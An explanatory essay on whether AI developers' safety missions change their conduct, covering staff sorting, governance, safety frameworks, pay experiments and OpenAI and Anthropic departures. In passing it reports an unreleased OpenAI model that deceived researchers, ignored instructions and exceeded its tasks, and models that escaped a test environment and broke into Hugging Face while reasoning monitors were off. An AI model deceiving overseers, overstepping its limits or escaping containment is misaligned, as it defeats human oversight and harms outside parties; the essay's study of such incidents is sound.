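# How a safety mission could shape what an AI developer does

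## What would it mean for a safety mission to change an AI company's conduct?

Some companies that develop advanced AI began with a declared purpose of making the technology safe. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A safety mission is a company's founding or chartered purpose of developing AI safely. People who study AI governance disagree about how closely a company's safety mission is connected to what it does. The answer affects how far governments and the public can rely on these companies to restrain themselves.

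### One release, four channels

Suppose a developer has finished training a model that customers are waiting for. A rival will release something similar within weeks, but the team that tests for dangerous behaviour wants another month. OpenAI faced a decision close to this in September 2026 over GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI held the model back, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

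We can know that a company waited without knowing why. A safety mission could have pushed it towards waiting through at least four causal channels.

One way a safety mission could change a company's conduct is through sorting, in which people who care about safety choose the company, get hired and stay. In a release decision, these people report a bad test result instead of hiding it, their manager takes the report seriously, and the chief executive knows that overruling them may bring resignations. But staff power does not always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and the board rehired him within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its initial commitments.

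A governance constraint is a legal power or duty that limits what leaders may decide or lets others replace them. It matters most when it belongs to a mission guardian, a person or body with the power to put the mission above investors' wishes. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to models and that its requests for more data had held up others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and notes that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers.

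A developer also has reason to wait if it has promised to. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the company must also apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders can overrule their advisers, but if they release a model without adequate safeguards, they break a public commitment. The reputational commitment cost is the trust, staff, customers or political standing that the company then loses.

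Finally, customers may pay for the extra month. Safety differentiation means winning customers or charging higher prices because buyers see a product or its supplier as safer than rivals. A bank that plans to let a model act inside its own systems has good reason to prefer one that stays within its instructions, and losing the bank may cost the developer more than the delay. But the bank will pay only to avoid harms it would suffer itself. Many of the gravest worries about AI concern externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction, so the buyer and seller have little reason to price them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and few of OpenAI's customers would have paid extra to protect it.

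### Measuring against the same company without a mission

A mission effect is the difference between what a company does and what it would do with the same money, rivals and technology but no mission. Suppose a company finds that its new model oversteps its instructions, and delays the release by thirty days. Without the mission, it would have delayed by ten days, because such software sells badly. The mission effect is twenty days. If the company would have delayed by thirty days anyway, the effect is zero, even if its leaders sincerely cite the mission when they announce the delay.

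Nobody can observe how the same company would behave without its mission, so researchers have to compare it with rivals founded for other reasons, or with itself before and after some change. It is easy to credit the mission with too much, and some careful conduct is required by law. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer subject to the same rules would need to meet them even without a safety mission. Any effect of the mission has to lie in practices that go beyond current legal requirements, and OpenAI states that its older framework includes some.

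Industry custom causes a similar problem. Several developers have adopted safety frameworks, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists features they share, including conditions for halting development, set times for evaluations and arrangements for oversight. Publishing a framework is therefore weak evidence that a developer's mission affects its conduct, but following one even when that reduces sales is much better evidence.

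A safety mission can also change a company's conduct for the worse. In the post announcing its governance structure, Anthropic argued that effective safety research depends on building frontier (the most capable) models, and that commercial success greatly helps pay for them. A leader who believes this could release a model sooner for the sake of the mission.

Because the definition holds rivals and money fixed, it also leaves out whether founding another AI company, with a mission that attracted talent and investment, sped up the whole field. A company could be more careful than an otherwise identical one without the mission, and its founding could still have sped up the race.

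### Anthropic and OpenAI

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It sells access to its Claude models and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of those materially affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, defines that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" so that humanity benefits over the long term. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board. The shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering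 that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its early tax filings described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger-scale research, and that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the corporation's shares when the change took effect and appoints its whole board. Both bodies have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share offering in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. The analyst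 Nate Elliott remarks in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) that the company has few other places to find the enormous capital it needs.

The shared legal form, the public benefit corporation, constrains directors less than its name suggests. Anthropic wrote that this status allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public, and gave this as its reason for adding the trust.

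### Why the statement alone changes nothing

A safety mission written into a charter can delay a release only if someone wants to act on it, is obliged to, or has an incentive to. Sorting supplies people who want to, and governance constraints create the obligation. The incentive comes from the rewards of safety differentiation and the penalties for breaking a promise.

OpenAI's history shows how loosely a mission's wording and a company's conduct can be connected. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the company's annual tax filings. The 2016 and 2017 filings include a wish to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 filing, released in November 2025, contains neither "safe" nor "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who first noticed the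 change, reads it as a signal that profits now rank above safety. OpenAI says its words and approach changed to serve the same goal.

OpenAI's next actions do not fit the simplest version of Ebrahim's reading. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came a month later. By the same standard, a missing word would also count against Anthropic, whose chartered purpose contains "responsible" but not "safe".

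Ebrahim's stronger argument is about what a mission does rather than what it signals: boards are hard to hold to account for safety when the mission does not mention it. OpenAI's defenders can reply that the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring only on the condition that directors consider nothing but the mission in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain regards this as the most important concession the two officials won. But the condition would do more for safety if the mission mentioned it.

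Google's 2004 prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but it was not legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

### Which conduct a mission could affect

Release timing is the easiest conduct to see from outside, and it draws most of the attention. A mission could matter as much in testing before a release, where staff can search hard for a model's dangerous abilities or stop once the model passes. Being careful about security also costs money. Anthropic's example of what its trust might insist on is putting protection strong enough to stop a nation-state ahead of being first to market. OpenAI later acknowledged that, during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, it was not running the monitors that read its models' reasoning.

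A safety mission could also change research spending by putting computers and people on safety work instead of the next product. It could change usage limits too, which are the rules on what customers may do with a model and what the model will refuse. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their models' guardrails as they face more competition, including from open Chinese models with fewer guardrails.

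Disclosure covers what a company reveals about its tests and accidents, and how soon. It requires more than willingness, because the company must first know what happened. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Outsiders can check a company's launch decisions far more easily than how it funds safety work internally. A postponed launch makes the news, but a one-third cut to a testing team's computing budget probably does not. Evidence about the effects of missions therefore tends to overrepresent launches, and a company could look careful on that evidence while cutting safety spending elsewhere.

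### Convictions as a rival explanation

Suppose a company's founders fear that advanced AI could do great harm. That fear leads them to write a safety mission and to hold back risky models. Neither the mission nor the caution causes the other, so removing the mission from the charter would not change the company's conduct.

Anthropic is a hard case because any caution it has shown may come from its founders rather than from its mission. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, still run the company, and the seven co-founders together hold a special share with just over half the votes on most shareholder matters.

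The two explanations can be told apart only when the leaders change, change their minds, or clash with someone who holds power in the mission's name. Altman's dismissal was such a clash. One of the directors involved later said the aim had been to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The directors, who were formally responsible for the mission, acted on it against the chief executive and lost, and most of those who had fired him soon left the board.

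Founders' convictions can also shape a company's conduct first, and its mission later. Founders who distrust their successors, or their own future judgment under temptation, may make the mission legally binding. The mission would then have almost no effect while the founders stayed in charge and stayed worried, and would change the company's conduct only afterwards.

### Why it matters which channel operates

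Two companies might each delay a model by a month, one because large customers insist on safety tests and the other because a board committee can block the release. From outside, they look the same. Then a rival launches a much stronger product, and each week of delay costs ten times what it did before. The first company's customers begin to leave for the stronger product, so the company loses its reason to wait. The second company's committee can still block the release, but whether it does depends on its members' nerve and on whether anyone who stands to lose money can remove them.

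Anthropic has written that in most of its day-to-day decisions, the public benefit does not conflict with commercial success. If so, those decisions reveal little about whether its mission changes its conduct, because a purely commercial company would make them too. Kreps similarly writes that the real test comes when public benefit requires sacrifice. Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to the worry about AI risk, thought Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its prospectus. But a prospectus is written for investors, so a company might play down that willingness whether or not it intended to make the sacrifices.

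## Does a safety mission change who joins, who stays and what staff can influence?

To change a company's conduct through its staff, a safety mission must attract applicants who care about safety, enough of them must stay, and they must be able to affect decisions. Experiments provide fairly good evidence about whom a mission attracts. Evidence about who stays is harder to interpret because the AI companies with missions have also paid well and grown fast. Most of the evidence about staff influence comes from disputes that became public.

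### Why a believer might accept less pay

The standard theory comes from *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005), which models an employer who hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort determines the chance of success, but the employer cannot see it, so he offers a bonus for success. A mission, in this model, is anything about the project or the employer that makes some people value success beyond the money it brings them. The worker chooses effort e = b + θ, where b is the bonus and θ is the value she places on success itself, so a one-dollar increase in either raises her effort by the same amount.

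Suppose an engineer is choosing between two companies, each of which gains $600,000 if her project succeeds. The effort needed for a probability e of success costs her the equivalent of e²/2 million dollars. She doesn't care about the first company's mission. If that company offers a bonus of b million dollars for success, its expected profit is (0.6 − b) × b million dollars. It maximises this by offering $300,000, and she works hard enough to give the project a 30% chance of success. She shares the second company's mission, so success there is worth $200,000 to her on top of any bonus. That company's expected profit is (0.6 − b) × (b + 0.2) million dollars, which it maximises by offering only $200,000. She still works harder than she would at the first company, and the chance of success rises to 40%.

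Her expected pay is $90,000 at the first company and $80,000 at the second. She still prefers the second, because her pay plus her satisfaction, minus the cost of her effort, comes to $80,000 there and $45,000 at the first. The second company's expected profit is also higher, at $160,000 compared with $90,000 at the first.

If a rival makes her an offer worth $125,000 after the cost of effort, the second company has to raise her bonus to $300,000 to keep her. A worker who did not care about the mission would need $500,000, so the mission still saves the company $200,000, even though her bonus has gone up by half. Besley and Ghatak use this effect to explain a finding that American nonprofit hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as competition grew. High pay at a company with a mission therefore does not prove that the mission has stopped working. To judge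 that, we would need to know what offers its staff turned down.

The theory also predicts that workers will end up with employers who share their mission, because a well-matched pair produces more to divide between them. But the worker in the theory cares about the project's success, which doesn't necessarily make her cautious. For example, an engineer who thinks the world is safer if Anthropic has the best AI model will work evenings to finish that model sooner.

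Besley and Ghatak address conduct more directly when they let the employer choose the mission. For an AI developer, the mission could be a point on a scale where 0 means releasing a model as soon as it sells and 1 means finishing every test first. In their worked case, a leader who can commit in advance picks a point halfway between his own ideal and the worker's, because her extra motivation is worth more to him than getting his way. A leader who cannot commit hires her and then picks his own ideal. Staff preferences therefore change policy only if the company can make a binding promise. Besley and Ghatak note that the fear of "mission drift" makes motivated people harder to recruit, and they count this as an argument for giving trustees responsibility for protecting the mission. They also warn that a workforce matched to a mission resists change, which is a disadvantage in most organisations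 but could be an advantage in one under pressure to drop its safeguards.

### What social claims do to a pool of applicants

Nobody has randomly assigned a safety mission to an AI company, but economists have run similar experiments with small employers. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two of them. The first used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Burbano told some workers about the employer's charitable giving and told a control group nothing. Each worker then named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano drew the actual payment at random and gave the task only to workers whose minimum was no higher than that amount, so they gained nothing by overstating it.

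Among the 434 workers in the final sample, the control group asked for 15.8 cents on average, and those who read about the employer's charity asked for 14.0, about 12% less. The difference is only marginally significant. It came largely from workers with perfect approval ratings, who normally asked for about 7 cents more than everyone else and gave up about 6 of those cents after reading about the charity.

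In the second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was hiring on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Applicants who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid an average of $73 for a data-entry job, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. But the sample was only 79 people, and the gap shrinks to around $30 after removing a few very high bids and adjusting for workers' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent customer service, and Burbano could not separate the effects of the two claims.

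In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) studied who applies for jobs by setting up a working data-entry company and advertising in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details and received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Half the versions of the email added four sentences explaining that some clients were charities and that the company charged them only its costs. The added sentences increased applications by about 25%, while raising the wage from $11 to $15 increased them by about 32%.

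The company then hired some of the applicants for ten days of work. On alternate days it told every worker that the day's client was a charity. This let Hedblom and colleagues separate the email's effect on who applied from the effect of a good cause on anyone doing the work. Workers recruited with the social message spent about 15% less time on each item and were slightly more accurate. Telling workers that the client was a charity separately cut the time per item by 24%. Combining the social message with the higher wage attracted the best recruits, so a company can benefit from its mission without paying low wages.

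These are large effects for a few sentences of text, and two research teams found them with different employers. But the work was data entry, and AI researchers who can choose between several employers offering millions of dollars may respond differently. Burbano also asked her workers how they had understood the charity message, and the answers that best predicted a low pay demand were about the employer being trustworthy and treating staff well. Selfish people want an employer like that too, so a social claim can attract fast, accurate and inexpensive workers who do not particularly share the company's values. Neither study tested whether the recruits would be more likely to object to a harmful instruction.

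### When a good cause excuses bad work

Another experiment found that workers cheated more when they were told their employer would donate to charity. List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe images and paid part of the wage in advance. Workers could cheat by taking the money and leaving, or by reporting that a readable image was unreadable. Cheating was about 20% more common among those who read that the employer would donate to UNICEF's education programmes. The journal version of the paper covers more than 1,500 workers and reports a 24% increase.

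List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. Cheating was most common when the message said the donation was made "on behalf of" the workers. That wording raised the number of cheaters by 30%, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*. In a second experiment, the employer took the donations out of workers' wages. Cheating rose by 25% when 5% of the wage went to charity, and by 53% when 29% did. Annoyance at the lower wage may explain part of the 53% rise.

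Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found that workers misreported less of their work after reading about their employer's social responsibility. They paid workers to phone a list of numbers for market research and report the results. The researchers secretly owned the numbers, so they knew which calls had taken place. Workers who had read the message misreported 0.65 fewer calls out of five, about the same improvement as from signing an honour code. The message had no effect on false claims for bonuses. Burbano and Chiles point out that the main results in List and Momeni's working paper were significant only with the phrase about acting on the workers' behalf, which they consider untypical of how real companies talk.

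List and Momeni's wording is less unusual for AI companies. A developer with a safety mission tells its engineers that their own work makes the world safer, which is closer to that wording than to a statement about corporate donations. At an AI company, the equivalent of an idle transcription worker would be an engineer who lets a doubtful test result pass because she already works for the careful company. This is a guess from a very different setting, but it means we cannot assume that people who believe in a mission will behave better in every respect.

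### Who joins Anthropic and OpenAI, and who stays

Anthropic tries to select for belief in its safety mission through a separate culture interview, according to 虎嗅's *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), a Chinese business commentary. Interviewers assess whether candidates put the mission first, are kind and modest, and can handle complex problems. They discourage people who do not fit.

Besley and Ghatak's model assumes that employers can see which workers are motivated, but real interviewers cannot, and higher pay gives candidates more reason to fake motivation. Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wage bill exceeds $100,000 per employee per month. A candidate who wants that money can easily learn what to say about safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to share this worry. He warned staff that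 a growing number of people were joining for the money instead of the mission, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

Two firms have published figures on whether people stay. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, uses a database that tracks more than 650 million professionals. Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains that SignalFire's retention rate is the share of employees still at a company two years after joining. Newer figures from the data firm Zeki, which Fortune (2026) published in August, compare hires with departures among research and advanced engineering staff.

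| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki, in Fortune) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic leads on both measures, but its retention rate is only two percentage points higher than that of DeepMind, a division of Google. If the safety mission explains Anthropic's retention, something else explains why DeepMind's is almost as high.

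The gap in Zeki's figures looks much bigger, but most of it could be due to differences in growth. Suppose two companies each have 100 researchers and each lose five in a year. One grows by 10% and so hires 15 people, three for every departure. The other doubles in size and hires 105, or 21 for every departure. Both lose the same share of their staff, yet their ratios are about as far apart as Meta's and Anthropic's. The method of counting matters too. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, an undated report on engineers, puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in the same group, with all three growing their teams two to three times faster than they lose people.

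Movement between companies is also hard to interpret. Fortune (2025), using SignalFire's data, reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that at DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If these ratios count people, they depend on the size of each company. When a company of 2,000 and a company of 500 each lose 4% of their staff to the other, 80 people move one way and 20 the other, a ratio of 4 to 1 with no difference in preference. Size alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 8 to 1, so Anthropic was probably the more attractive employer, but we can't tell why from these figures.

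### Pay, shares and success as rival explanations

The best test of whether Anthropic's staff would give up money came in the summer of 2025, when Meta offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. Amodei said he would not match the offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached, and that people were staying anyway (OODA Loop summarises the interview). 虎嗅 counts only two departures from Anthropic to Meta, both by former Meta employees, compared with dozens from OpenAI.

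This looks like the discount in Besley and Ghatak's model, but Anthropic's staff also owned shares. A researcher with $5 million in unvested shares who expected them to triple would expect to lose $15 million by leaving, so she might turn down a $10 million offer for financial reasons alone. Anthropic's value did rise steeply afterwards. The company's IPO in November 2026 allows a better test, because people who came for the money have less reason to stay once they can sell their shares freely and have collected most of what the company owes them.

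Success attracts people as well. Many researchers want to work on the strongest models, with plenty of computing power and colleagues they admire. A recruiter's ranking from August 2026 suggests that a company can keep its staff without a safety mission. According to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), the head of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers named Anthropic, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, the data company Palantir, and DeepMind as the five American technology companies whose staff are hardest to poach. Nobody joins Palantir for the sake of AI safety, but its staff may well believe in a different mission. That would support Besley and Ghatak's theory without being evidence about caution.

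Pay and success do not explain everything either. In the period SignalFire measured, OpenAI had the most popular AI product in the world and paid extremely well, yet it kept a smaller share of its recruits than Anthropic did. Some of the people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic have said that safety was the reason. The mission probably made a real difference to people who work on safety, but it is much less clear that it did for the far larger number who build and sell products.

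### Rapid growth and dilution

SignalFire's 80% figure covers people who joined Anthropic by the spring of 2023, when the company was small and few of today's employees worked there. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has worked there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If he is right, half the staff in November 2026 had joined since about February.

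Hiring can make mission-minded staff a minority even as their number grows. For example, if a company has 1,000 employees, 60% of whom joined mainly for the mission, and hires 2,000 more, 30% of whom joined for that reason, the number of mission-minded staff doubles from 600 to 1,200. Their share of the workforce, however, falls from 60% to 40%.

Headcount is a crude measure of influence, because the founders and early employees hold senior posts. 虎嗅 reports that Amodei spends between a third and 40% of his time maintaining the culture, and newcomers who arrive for the money may come to share their colleagues' concerns. But Amodei needs to spend that time because growth makes the culture harder to maintain, and commercial success speeds up growth. Sorting is therefore likely to weaken as a company with a mission succeeds.

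### From daily choices to public objections

Staff influence a company mostly through routine decisions, such as how hard an evaluator looks for a dangerous ability or whether a manager allows another week to investigate an odd result. People who care about safety could make thousands of these decisions differently. A safety mission's effect on who joins and stays may matter most here, though outsiders have almost no way to measure it.

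AI is also changing how many of these choices people make themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. People who see less of the work have fewer chances to notice problems. But each remaining employee directs more of it, and hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment than on technical expertise. The values of a small group could come to matter more, provided that its members check the agents' work.

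When quiet influence fails, an employee can object or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and saw that each affects the other. An objection carries more weight when the employee threatens to resign. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to resign, which can leave nobody to object to it.

A resignation hurts a company if the person is hard to replace, if others follow, or if the public learns why. OpenAI's staff met all three conditions in November 2023 and used that leverage to bring back the chief executive. Safety researchers usually have less leverage, because there are fewer of them and their absence does not delay the next product and may even speed it up.

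### OpenAI's safety staff, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks.

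Others left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In August he estimated that the number of staff working on the long-term risks of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic that month to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for more powerful AI, left in October, and the company broke up his team too.

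This was exit on a large scale, and there is little sign that it made OpenAI more careful at the time. The company lost expertise and suffered some embarrassment, but it kept releasing products. It also lost many of the people most likely to object to the next decision, as Hirschman would have predicted.

The departures led to one clear change, in OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI had asked people who left to agree not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the press exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them. In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged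 in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, and said the company would not enforce those terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

Kokotajlo's case shows how owning valuable shares can discourage employees from speaking up even where no contract forbids it. An employee with $10 million in shares loses $1 million if a delayed release lowers the price by 10%. She may sincerely want the delay and still find the arguments against it more persuasive than she would have before she held the shares. The same shares can make a person rich enough to resign, so they could eventually free some people to speak. At Anthropic, shares also give employees influence inside the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

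The most serious recent dispute over staff's freedom to speak up began on October 9, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was part of his job.

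Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers passed on and what the rules said. A company that lets evaluators in needs rules about what they may see, and safety researchers can break those rules. But the dismissals could silence people even if OpenAI is right. A colleague who is thinking of telling METR about a worrying result now has to work out what she is allowed to share, and could lose her job if she gets it wrong. The three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

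OpenAI slowed its training in August and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, two years after many of its safety staff had left, so it may still care about safety. A company can evidently be cautious about a model and hard on its internal critics within the same few weeks. But if the caution came from leaders and not from staff, it will last only as long as the leaders want it to.

### Departures from Anthropic

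Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company, and they remain the strongest example of employees acting on a disagreement about safety. Anthropic has since had fewer public departures of this kind than OpenAI, and none as large as OpenAI's in 2024. Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025 after only about six months to join Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, and made no public complaint about safety.

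Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February 2026 is more relevant. He led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, and he wrote in an open letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, both in himself and within the organisation. He did not criticise any particular decision by the company. Leike's criticism of OpenAI was more specific, so it is stronger evidence. Still, Sharma was senior and had direct knowledge, and his letter describes the pressure we would expect in a fast-growing company.

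Few resignations can mean that staff are content with the company's safety work, that their shares are too valuable to leave, or that people who care about safety see nowhere better to go. A safety researcher at OpenAI can threaten to move to Anthropic, where Leike went. A safety researcher at Anthropic who loses faith in it has no equally prominent company to choose, so her threat to resign is weaker. Some employees try to influence governments instead. In July 2026 Ben Mann, who has been at Anthropic since its founding, signed an open letter from AI insiders to the US government (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

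### What other companies lose

If Anthropic attracts safety-minded people, other developers may lose them. A quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind now go to Anthropic, according to The Business Index newsletter's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind’s Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026). Most of them are probably not safety specialists. John Jumper, who moved in June 2026, is known for sharing a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, not for safety work. But Leike and Schulman were safety specialists, and each left a company that had few people who could replace him.

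Suppose a company needs about ten people with authority to argue properly for a delay. If one company has 90 such people and another has five, moving five from the first to the second would make little difference at the first but could change decisions at the second. The least careful company may matter more than the most careful one, because a dangerous model does harm no matter who releases it. By this reasoning, if safety-minded staff gather at Anthropic, they could make Anthropic safer but leave the industry as a whole more dangerous.

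One good reply is that researchers who work together can produce safety methods that every company then uses, and they may do this better in a large group with access to a strong model. Another is that Anthropic gives safety staff at other companies somewhere else to work, which gives their employers a reason to listen to them. This second reply is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI's safety staff had that option in 2024 and OpenAI let them leave. The first reply depends on how much Anthropic's safety research changes what its rivals do, which nobody has measured.

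### Believers judging their own company

People who join a company because they trust its purpose may become poor judges of its choices. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, a model that helped start the race they worry about. Critics in the AI safety community see the same pattern in Anthropic's argument that good safety research requires frontier models. Employees who accept that argument can support almost any release. Their belief in the mission also makes them work harder and complain less, so they would look unusually happy to outsiders.

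The argument leads to the same conclusion whether or not a particular model is ready, though a person can hold it for good reasons. Selecting staff who share the mission makes this harder to correct, because an interview that screens out people who don't share it may also screen out people who doubt that the company serves it. Burbano and Chiles's survey offers slight evidence to the contrary. An employer's social responsibility reduced people's stated willingness to lie only when they believed the employer was really doing good, so this kind of loyalty depends on what people think the company is doing.

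A company could easily test whether its staff judge a release decision differently when they think it is a rival's. It could describe the same decision to half of them as its own and to the other half as a rival's, then ask both groups whether the model should be released.

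## Can a charter, trust or foundation make leaders put safety first?

Employees who want to hold back a model usually have to persuade someone with the authority to do it. In an American company, that authority comes from the board. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company. Even shareholders who own most of the shares cannot order the chief executive to delay a release and can only elect directors who might.

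By default, this chain favours profit, because most shareholders want their shares to rise. Founders who want a mission to count can write a purpose into the company's charter, so that directors have to consider it. They can also let someone other than investors choose the directors, or give a committee the power to stop a release even if the chief executive objects. Anthropic relies mostly on who chooses its directors. OpenAI also has a committee that can stop a release.

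### What public benefit status requires

Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which requires directors to balance shareholders' interests against the public's but does not specify how much weight to give each. Directors can therefore claim to have met this requirement whether they nearly always put revenue first or nearly always put safety first.

Courts give directors wide discretion. Under the Delaware statute, directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board learns that a new model sometimes deceives its testers. The directors question the safety team for an afternoon, then vote to release the model because a rival is about to launch. A shareholder who sued would have to show that no sensible person could have voted that way. She would almost certainly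 lose, as she would if the board had voted to wait. Her case would be much stronger if the directors had never read the test results.

Under the statute, only shareholders can bring such a case, although the purpose is supposed to benefit the public. They must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, at least $2 million in shares, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on the day after trading began. At that price, $2 million is about 22,500 shares, while 2% of Anthropic would be worth roughly $30 billion. The listing therefore made it far easier to qualify to sue, though not to win, and many early employees probably qualify.

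Public benefit corporation status is more useful to leaders who want to be careful. A TechCrunch report, relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), describes it as protection against lawsuits from investors angry about safety decisions. It adds less protection than that suggests, because directors of ordinary companies can also delay a product if they think the delay will pay off in the long run. The difference is clearest when a company is for sale. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who decide to sell it for cash must seek the best price, while directors of a public benefit corporation could accept less from a buyer they expect to be more careful.

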